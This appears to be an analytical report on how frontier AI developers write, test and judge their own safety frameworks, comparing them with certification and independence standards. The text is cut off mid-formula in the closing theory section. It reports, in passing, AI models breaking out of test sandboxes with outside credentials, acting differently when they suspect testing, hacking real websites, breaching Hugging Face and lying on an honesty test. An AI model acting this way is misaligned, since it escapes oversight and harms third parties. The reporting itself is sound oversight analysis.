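# Self-certified safety: when AI developers build and judge their own safety measures

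## What it means for a developer to certify its own safety

Self-certification means that the maker of a product also declares that it meets a safety standard. This is the usual arrangement at frontier developers, the companies whose artificial intelligence (AI) systems are among the most capable, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies write the rules on when a system is safe enough to release, design and run most of the tests, and judge the results. Outside organisations now take part in some of the testing, but the company generally still decides whether to call a system safe.

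Developers usually set out the rules in a safety framework, a published policy in which they name the dangerous capabilities they test for and explain what they will do if they find them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. All twelve describe protections for released models, nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

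### One model, from training to release

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products built on the same language model, illustrate the process. Before the model exists, staff describe a way an AI system could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They then set a threshold, the level of capability at which the framework requires stronger protection. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

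Staff then design and run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Some consist of exam questions, and others are trials that measure how much the model helps people with a task. Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, or the results would understate the danger.

Next, someone compares the results with the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model had CB-1 capabilities and fell short of CB-2. That finding determines the safeguards, the measures that reduce harm from a model, such as trained refusals, misuse filters and monitoring. Anthropic gave Fable, the version open to everyone, the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, and limited the less restricted Mythos to vetted users. Developers also test the safeguards, usually by having people try to get round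 them.

A person or committee with authority over the release then signs off; who this is varies by company. Finally, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the tests and safeguards for that model. Some developers also publish a risk report, a written argument that the risk from their models is at a stated level. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic explained why it had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low".

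The process moves fast. Anthropic dated the 5.1 system card 1 September 2026 and published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) ten weeks later, on 9 November.

### The standard, the test and the verdict

A developer can judge its own work at three points on this path: when it writes the standard, runs the test, and decides whether the standard has been met. People who certify ordinary goods have long kept these steps separate. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, has separate entries for a "specified requirement", for "testing", for the "decision" on whether the requirement has been met, and for "attestation", the public statement that follows a positive decision. For example, a laboratory can measure the pressure at which a pipe bursts without judging whether the pipe is fit for sale.

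AI safety certification departs furthest from normal practice in who writes the standard. Manufacturers in many industries declare their own goods safe, but they typically do so against a standard that someone else wrote. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US standards agency NIST, adopts a definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". A developer's safety framework meets neither condition. Recent law has not changed this much. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds they use, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. The passages METR reproduces from both show that the developer fills in the content.

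Whoever writes the standard also decides what it leaves out. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers only the cord, so a pass gives no assurance about the heating element. AI developers' frameworks differ in what they cover. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation and misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) alongside weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Meta's covered only hacking and chemical and biological risks.

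A developer that writes its own safety standard can also rewrite it. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reached version 3.4 in July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0. When version 3.0 loosened some earlier commitments, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on for important decisions. The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. Frameworks probably should change as knowledge improves, and all twelve companies on METR's list provide for updates, but this means outsiders cannot treat the current text as a fixed standard.

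Choices made in testing are harder to see. Before releasing the 5.2 models, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine the model. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of them, against 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement on a consistent measure, but the absolute figure depends on which scenarios Anthropic's staff picked and what they counted as a breach. Anthropic also volunteered that the new models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

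People can disagree about the verdict even when they accept the measurements. Around the time of that release, METR estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times, but Anthropic judged that its threshold for this kind of acceleration had not been crossed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz considered that judgement indefensible given METR's figure. The case is less clear-cut than he suggests, because METR's estimate concerned a later internal model, though he considers it close in capability to the released one.

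Mowshowitz makes a more general complaint about the biology tests, though he agrees with their outcome. Graders estimated that reproducing expert teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, an earlier Claude model. Anthropic judged that this fell short of CB-2, and Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have reached it.

A developer can have outsiders test its model and still set the safety standard and judge whether the model meets it. Anthropic did this with the 5.2 release. The UK government's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the underlying model before the release, but Anthropic itself rated the risk as low.

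### Who counts as an outsider

The ISO/IEC scheme used in certification classifies checks by the checker's relation to the product. A first-party check is done by the organisation that provides the product. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a buyer, a consumer group, or a regulator that protects the public. A third-party check is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The AI field uses "third-party evaluator" more loosely, for any organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims, including government institutes.

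Control matters more than the name on the payroll. If an outside firm acts on the maker's behalf and under its control, ISO/IEC still counts the work as first-party. This bears on AI because developers use outsiders for quite different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, distinguishes three:

- confirmation, where outsiders check whether the developer did its own assessment properly;
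- robustness, where they test the same claim by methods of their own choosing;
- supplementation, where they lend the developer expertise or extra hands.

An expert who designs a biology test to a developer's specifications is supplementing, and under the ISO/IEC rule that may well be first-party work. Developers can also gain control over the other two kinds of work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that when assessors see non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

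ISO/IEC calls a first-party statement of conformity a "declaration" and reserves "certification" for third parties, so "self-certification" is strictly a contradiction in terms, though the phrase is still common. According to Carnahan and Phelps, industries generally rely on declarations when a faulty product would do little harm, when the law punishes those who sell one, or when there is a good way to pull it from the market.

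Frontier AI fails the low-stakes test by its developers' own account, since their safety frameworks exist to deal with severe harm. Withdrawal works only in part, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall a stolen copy or instructions a user has already followed.

### Three kinds of independence

The term "independent" also needs defining. The usual definition comes from software engineering. IEEE (2005), the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, set it out in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012 on verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a product meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking whether it serves its intended use. IEEE divides the independence of the people who do this work into three parts.

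Technical independence means the checkers took no part in building the system, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools or at least check shared ones for faults. Managerial independence means they answer to a separate organisation. They choose what to examine, how and when, and they report findings to the programme's managers without first clearing them with the developers. Financial independence means someone outside the development organisation controls their budget, so that nobody can block an unwelcome inquiry by withholding funds.

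IEEE then grades five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
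| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, checking that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

An AI company's safety team is at best "internal" in IEEE's terms. The term "embedded" can be confusing because, in AI, an "embedded evaluator" is an outsider who works inside the developer with access close to that of its staff, which is much closer to IEEE's integrated form than to its embedded one.

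NASA has run a programme of independent software review since 1993. It says it set up the programme as a direct result of recommendations from the commission on the Challenger space shuttle accident and from the National Research Council. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* requires these reviews for human spaceflight, projects that cost more than a billion dollars and certain other high-priority missions. The reviewers must not have worked on the software. They report through a separate chain of command, set their own scope and methods, and have a budget that the developers do not manage. Under NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), they check whether the software will do what it should, avoid doing what it should not, and respond as expected under adverse conditions.

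Even here the separation has limits. The programme belongs to NASA and sits administratively under one of its space flight centres. Its reviewers assess whether a project has met the criteria for each milestone and recommend what to do next, but the project's managers make the decision. If central funding runs out, a project that qualifies for review must pay for its own or obtain a waiver. A NASA project cannot, however, write the rule that requires it to be reviewed.

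NASA offers some evidence that more distance from the developer helps reviewers find problems. It reports that new tools and new perspectives revealed issues in the Space Shuttle and International Space Station software well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both. But this is the programme's account of its own usefulness, so it warrants the same caution as any self-assessment.

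### The worry, and the case for insiders

One worry about frontier developers is that their safety teams work for the company whose systems they check, under the same leadership and on the same budget. Another is that the company decides which safety measures are adequate. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, bars release of a model with "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently" minimised the associated risks, and OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient.

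Internal checking can fail without anyone being dishonest. IEEE lists the ordinary ways this happens: checkers share the assumptions that hid the error from the builders, they push less hard because of their colleagues' opinions, and managers under deadline move the checking budget to development. Brundage and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, where a company racing for market position must also decide when its own system is too risky to release. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Several of these writers work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, so they have a stake too. How much a developer's own certification could prove, even under ideal conditions, is a separate theoretical question.

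The case for in-house work is still strong, and IEEE acknowledges its main point, that internal checkers have access to the staff who know the system. The Frontier Model Forum likewise cites internal teams' "deep knowledge" of their systems and how they built them, and argues that outside assessment can complement this work without replacing it. Much of the best evidence about a model exists only inside the company. Help Net Security reports that for the 5.2 models, Anthropic used monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings), as well as external tests.

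Insiders can also test a model halfway through training, when outsiders may not know it exists, and faults caught then are easier to fix than those found in the week of release. Few outside organisations can do such work rigorously and securely.

Insiders can also reach conclusions that are unflattering to their employer. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" is a small example, although it came after incidents that were already public.

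Brundage and colleagues accept most of this, and present outside audits as an addition to internal safety work. But they reject the idea that outsiders should have to take the company's word for the result. There is no dispute that repair falls to developers. When British and American government testers found safety problems in models before release, the developers fixed them, because nobody else could change the models.

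## What company documents show about who sets the standard, runs the tests and approves release

Frontier developers vary in how far they separate the jobs of writing safety rules, testing models and approving their release, and in how much they publish about this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* names an office-holder for almost every decision. OpenAI's framework names the bodies involved but describes them more briefly. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), the most useful guide is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which sets extracts from the frameworks side by side and prints five companies' answers to a survey. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technology. The institute also grades the companies, so its extracts are firmer evidence than its verdicts.

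### Who signs off

The three leading developers divide the work as follows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 | *Preparedness Framework* 2, April 2025 | *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who prepares the case | In-house experts draft a risk report and colleagues comment on it | The Preparedness team compiles the evidence and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | Google's own staff, with some commissioned outside testers |
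| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the recommendation | Not clearly assigned |
| Who can overrule | The board and the trust must approve in one special case, and otherwise learn of the decision afterwards | The board's Safety and Security Committee | No body named |
| Audit in the framework | Yearly outside review of procedure | Outside audits of security controls | None described |

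At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's safety policy, which the officer is responsible for carrying out. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Every three to six months, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues look for weak points in the draft, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for training and release, and tell the board and the trust afterwards.

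Under Anthropic's policy, the officer proposes changes to the rules, decides what their wording means, approves releases under them and receives reports that colleagues have breached them. Staff can take a complaint to an executive who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer must reach a board member. Even so, one person can help word a threshold, interpret it and then approve a model as falling below it.

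The board and the trust have a direct say in one situation. Anthropic may argue that its models add little risk because competitors' models pose the same dangers anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both bodies must approve the risk report. This extra approval seems sensible, since a company under commercial pressure could use the argument to justify almost anything. The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role.

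Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), both written soon after the August 2026 report came out, said the trust had not requested a review of it. Mowshowitz thought it should do so next time at the latest. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that by October METR had questioned the methodology of a risk report while affirming that the risk was low. The trust may therefore have requested a review since, or METR may have acted without a request, as it did when it reviewed the February report. In that earlier review, METR agreed with the report's conclusion about automated research but found the evidence inadequate.

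Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusion. The board or the trust can declare that the second condition holds. Anthropic itself decides whether the first does, so if it wrongly concluded that a model fell short of the threshold, the policy would not require outside review of that conclusion.

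Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations. For GPT-5, staff compiled internal and outside test results into a report for the group, which concluded that the model had reached the "High" threshold. The Preparedness team then compiled a second report on the safeguards.

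The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above them. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can delay a major release until its safety concerns are resolved, and the framework also allows it to reverse a decision. On paper, the committee has more power than Anthropic's policy gives its board over an ordinary release. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group. That would make the advice harder to ignore, but the group also consists of OpenAI leaders, so the decision would remain inside the company.

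Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer on these points. It names no board risk committee and describes no audit, and the institute could not tell which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives. Google may well have such a body that the framework doesn't mention, but outsiders have no way to know.

Meta's framework gives its board oversight of product and regulatory compliance but does not specify what power the board has over development or release. Meta commits to publishing a report with each frontier release that explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. xAI's August 2025 framework assigns particular risks to "risk owners" but names no internal body to monitor those risks and no one with overall oversight. Mowshowitz recalls Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. The institute's reviewers also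 found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

### Testers and builders

Most of these companies have safety teams that are, on paper, separate from the model builders. In the institute's survey, OpenAI listed eight lines of safety work, including dangerous-capability evaluations and the Preparedness team, under two senior researchers. Anthropic listed teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Meta named a team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment within Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that also builds its models. Google DeepMind left the question blank.

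The institute did not ask about reporting lines, which matter most for managerial independence in IEEE's sense, and none of the companies' answers covers them. A red team may have its own name and budget code while its head reports to the executive who has promised a launch date.

In one recent example, the same company set a target, measured its own progress and recorded success. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an in-house method for getting past its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match or beat everything outsiders found through its bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses. It planned to judge the result in a report comparing the two. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, and took it off its list of goals two weeks later. Comparing the method with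 outsiders' discoveries makes this a better test than a purely internal one, but Anthropic's staff still decided what counted as a more substantial finding.

Outside testers take part, but on terms that the developers largely set. In its answer on GPT-5.5, OpenAI named eight outside organisations that it works with on testing and described its ties to six. It listed the American and British government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to the company. It listed the other three, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, only as having no governance ties. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers and says it has measures to keep payment from influencing their conclusions. Both companies have the final say over what their own model documentation reports of the findings.

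Timing also affects what an outside test can change. OpenAI said in its survey response that outside testers finished after the model was already in broad use within the company. That order protects the public but not the company's own systems, where a model with hacking skills could do its first damage. Asked what safety testing it requires before broad internal use, OpenAI acknowledged that such use becomes a risk in itself once a model reaches "High" capability in cybersecurity, and said it was accelerating its work on evaluations and safeguards.

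The institute also asked whether each company had released the same version of its model that went through the final safety tests. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai said yes. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and had not mentioned them in the model's summary document. The index prints the same answer, including the references to Gemini, in OpenAI's column, presumably by mistake, so it gives no usable answer for OpenAI.

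### How the rules changed

Anthropic keeps the fullest public record of changes to its framework and its reasons for them. The record begins with the company's review of its own compliance during the policy's first year, in which it reported four lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and changed a test without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to show the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk.

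In three of these cases, the remedy included changing the policy. Version 2.0, in October 2024, lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, dropped the fixed safety margin, and replaced prespecified tests with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said, plausibly, that the short interval had pushed teams towards frequent tests instead of thorough ones, and that the best tests changed too fast for the board to approve them in advance. But the changes also made the policy easier to comply with and removed a fixed test whose result outsiders could have checked.

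A smaller change came in May 2025, when Version 2.2 dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that Anthropic's security had to withstand. That month, the company first released models under the stricter safeguards, which included that security standard. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

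Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy for version 3.0, in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic said this had not yet happened.

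Anthropic now promises to hold back a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. It may still pause in other circumstances. Mowshowitz concluded that the policy rests on trust because the company can change it at any time. Anthropic's argument explains why a single company might refuse to be bound, but it also supports a standard that someone else writes and applies to every developer. Anthropic accepts this in the policy, which recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

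The later revisions concern the thresholds themselves. In May 2026 Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" the people of concern, whereas the new wording covers only AI that can substitute for rare experts. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the revision better reflected the real threat. That may be true, since a weapons programme that still needs a rare expert is harder to start. But under the old wording, the company would have found it much harder to report that its models were below the threshold.

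The threshold for automated AI research has changed twice since the rewrite, in April and July. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress runs, or looks set to run, at twice both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen, and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make training three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain.

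Under the April version, doubling researchers' productivity would not count, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress. The July version also excluded a steady overall pace of progress, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect when improvement starts to feed on itself, and admitted that this has been hard to define. The wording helps explain how Anthropic could conclude that it had not crossed the threshold, even after hearing METR's estimate that AI was nearly doubling the speed of its research.

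Mowshowitz expects this pattern to continue. He predicts that a company will change a threshold, or find a reason to disregard it, if a model technically crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He also expects the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold if it stays below the line but is obviously dangerous. He thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good release decisions. But he objects that commitments exist to bind a company when it is convinced that they do not matter, which is when it is most likely to be rationalising.

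OpenAI's framework has moved in a similar direction. An earlier version allowed the company to release only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version allows it to release a "High" model once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the update as bringing stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The update did specify more carefully what a "High" model needs, but it also dropped the rule that would have kept such a model off the market.

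The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of failing to keep to that framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, according to Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI had classified the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The group argued that, under the framework, this classification alone required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

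OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to work unaided towards a goal over a long period. This makes some sense, because a model that tried to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company would need persistence as well as hacking skill. OpenAI gave much the same reasoning in its answer to the institute's survey. But Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the text was not ambiguous. OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so even on its own reading it could not firmly show that the model lacked the ability that would have triggered the safeguards.

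California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve a dispute over an unclear rule before a model ships. In this case, the company that wanted to release the model decided what the rule meant, and so in effect wrote part of it.

Six months later, in August 2026, OpenAI announced against its own interest that a new model had reached a higher threshold, because it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in response to this finding and to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing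 AI models, by another unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI also paused its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared the new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The framework did constrain the company, since the pause held up its largest planned run, but OpenAI was also rewriting the standard just as it began to apply.

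The institute found that Google DeepMind has also weakened its commitment to pausing in successive versions of its framework. In earlier versions, the company said it would put further deployment or development on hold. Gallagher also describes a dispute over whether Google followed its framework. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but she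 has no direct proof.

xAI supplies the plainest case of a company ignoring a number it had chosen. Its framework barred release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week after publishing the rule, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%.

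New laws have led companies to write a second framework alongside their first. Shortly before Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy it. Gallagher calls it much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding protections for each tier. It does cover hacking and harmful manipulation, which the *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves out. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) states that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended both the compliance framework and the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. The commitments with legal force may therefore be the less demanding ones.

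### Grading the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest recent attempt to score these documents. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies under 37 indicators, and five of the companies answered the institute's survey. Seven outside experts in AI and governance then graded each company in six areas. They used an absolute standard rather than ranking the companies against one another, and they chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades.

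On safety frameworks the grades were:

- Anthropic, B−
- OpenAI, C+
- Google DeepMind, C
- Meta, C−
- xAI, D

On the institute's scale, a B means a robust framework with minor gaps in scope or clarity, and a C means a basic one without clear thresholds or detail on governance. For governance and accountability, which includes company structure and whistleblower protection, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The reviewers said the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

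The institute keeps the individual experts' marks confidential, so readers cannot see how far they disagreed. The framework grades mostly reflect what companies have written down, so a company could raise its grade by publishing a better document without changing anything its staff do. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D− without having published a framework, a grade the reviewers attributed largely to the rules Chinese companies work under.

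Evidence on compliance is thinner. The companies themselves reported in the survey how far they had put their frameworks into practice, so these answers are also self-certified. Google DeepMind, the company with no audit in its framework and no clear decision-maker, answered that it had fully implemented its framework. Anthropic and Meta answered "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said that implementation was in progress. Google DeepMind's answer may be true, but nobody outside Google can test it. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts from 30 countries, which found that outside assessment of compliance remained limited.

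### What internal audit could separate

Large companies in other industries often have internal auditors, employees who examine activities they do not run and who report to the board as well as, or instead of, the managers in charge. The European Union's Code of Practice asks the AI developers that sign it to adopt this model. A signatory should appoint someone, such as a head of internal audit, to give the board or its supervisory arm assurance that the company's processes for managing severe risk are adequate. Internal auditors support this person, along with outside auditors where appropriate. A separate board committee oversees the risk management.

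Such a department would address a gap in the sign-off arrangements at several developers. Anthropic's board, for example, learns about risk decisions mainly from the executives who made them, although it also receives the internal feedback on each risk report. An auditor who answered to the board could tell it if staff had skipped a test or the release team had overruled the evaluation team. The auditor would keep an insider's access, and the arrangement would add what IEEE calls managerial independence.

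Internal audit would not create the other separations. The company would still pay the auditors, and its board, which has a duty to the company's interests, would receive their findings. Auditors also examine whether staff followed a standard, and in AI the company writes that standard. An audit of GPT-5.3-Codex might have established that OpenAI's staff followed the framework as its leaders understood it, without resolving the real dispute. Similarly, Gallagher argues that an outside auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic had designed it to be easy to meet.

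About once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether the resulting decisions were sound. It also promises regular internal reviews but does not say who carries them out or whom the reviewers report to. OpenAI's framework provides for independent audits of the security controls around "High" models. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe no audits.

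### What staff have said

Company insiders can describe pressures that policy documents don't record. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, later explained why the company gave up its binding commitments. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

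The two halves of this testimony deserve different weight. The first is an admission against his employer's interest and matches what outsiders would predict, but it also served as an argument for loosening the rules, so he had some reason to stress it. The second is a reassurance that only insiders can assess. Even if he is right on both counts, the case is troubling because outsiders could not have told from the published verdicts whether the pressure had influenced them.

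Staff also disagree among themselves about these verdicts. Before publishing its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model spend 24 minutes reviewing the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review noted that senior people had argued on both sides of the decision to raise the risk rating, a disagreement the rating alone does not show. It also objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and that Anthropic had entirely removed an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not revise the report to address them.

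How much the public hears from staff depends partly on the companies' rules about speaking up. Anthropic promises not to use contract terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. It shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom could object that the public version misleads. Until July 2026, its policy promised these reports to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said it restricted access because some of the material was sensitive and the company had grown. OpenAI tracks and investigates reports of possible breaches of its framework. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but judged that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company.

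### Rules on paper and conduct in practice

Anthropic's own disclosures show that a company can fail to apply a written safeguard without noticing. The company uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, and these filters are central to its published case that the models are safe to release. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms contractors use to rate and test the models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the problem.

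Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. The report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk and rated the risk as very low. Its writers appear to have described the safeguards as they believed them to be, and a reader who checked the report against the company's policy would have found no fault. Anthropic has since revised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low.

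Mowshowitz notes that a model had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 runs of Anthropic's evaluations, and that it hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only when it reviewed its past records after the trouble at OpenAI.

In both cases Anthropic found the fault itself and chose to publish it, which few outsiders could have forced it to do. It used another of its models to search conversations on the contractor platforms for harm. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that its existence made it more likely that there are similar faults the company does not know about.

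## Theory: how much a developer's own pass can prove

Passing a safety test is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe system would have failed it. A silent smoke alarm, for example, is no evidence against a fire if its battery is flat. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, building on Karl Popper, calls a sufficiently demanding test severe. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies her idea to prediction software by treating a claim as credible when it has passed a test that would very probably have exposed a flaw.

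### What one pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on this:

P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ P(pass)

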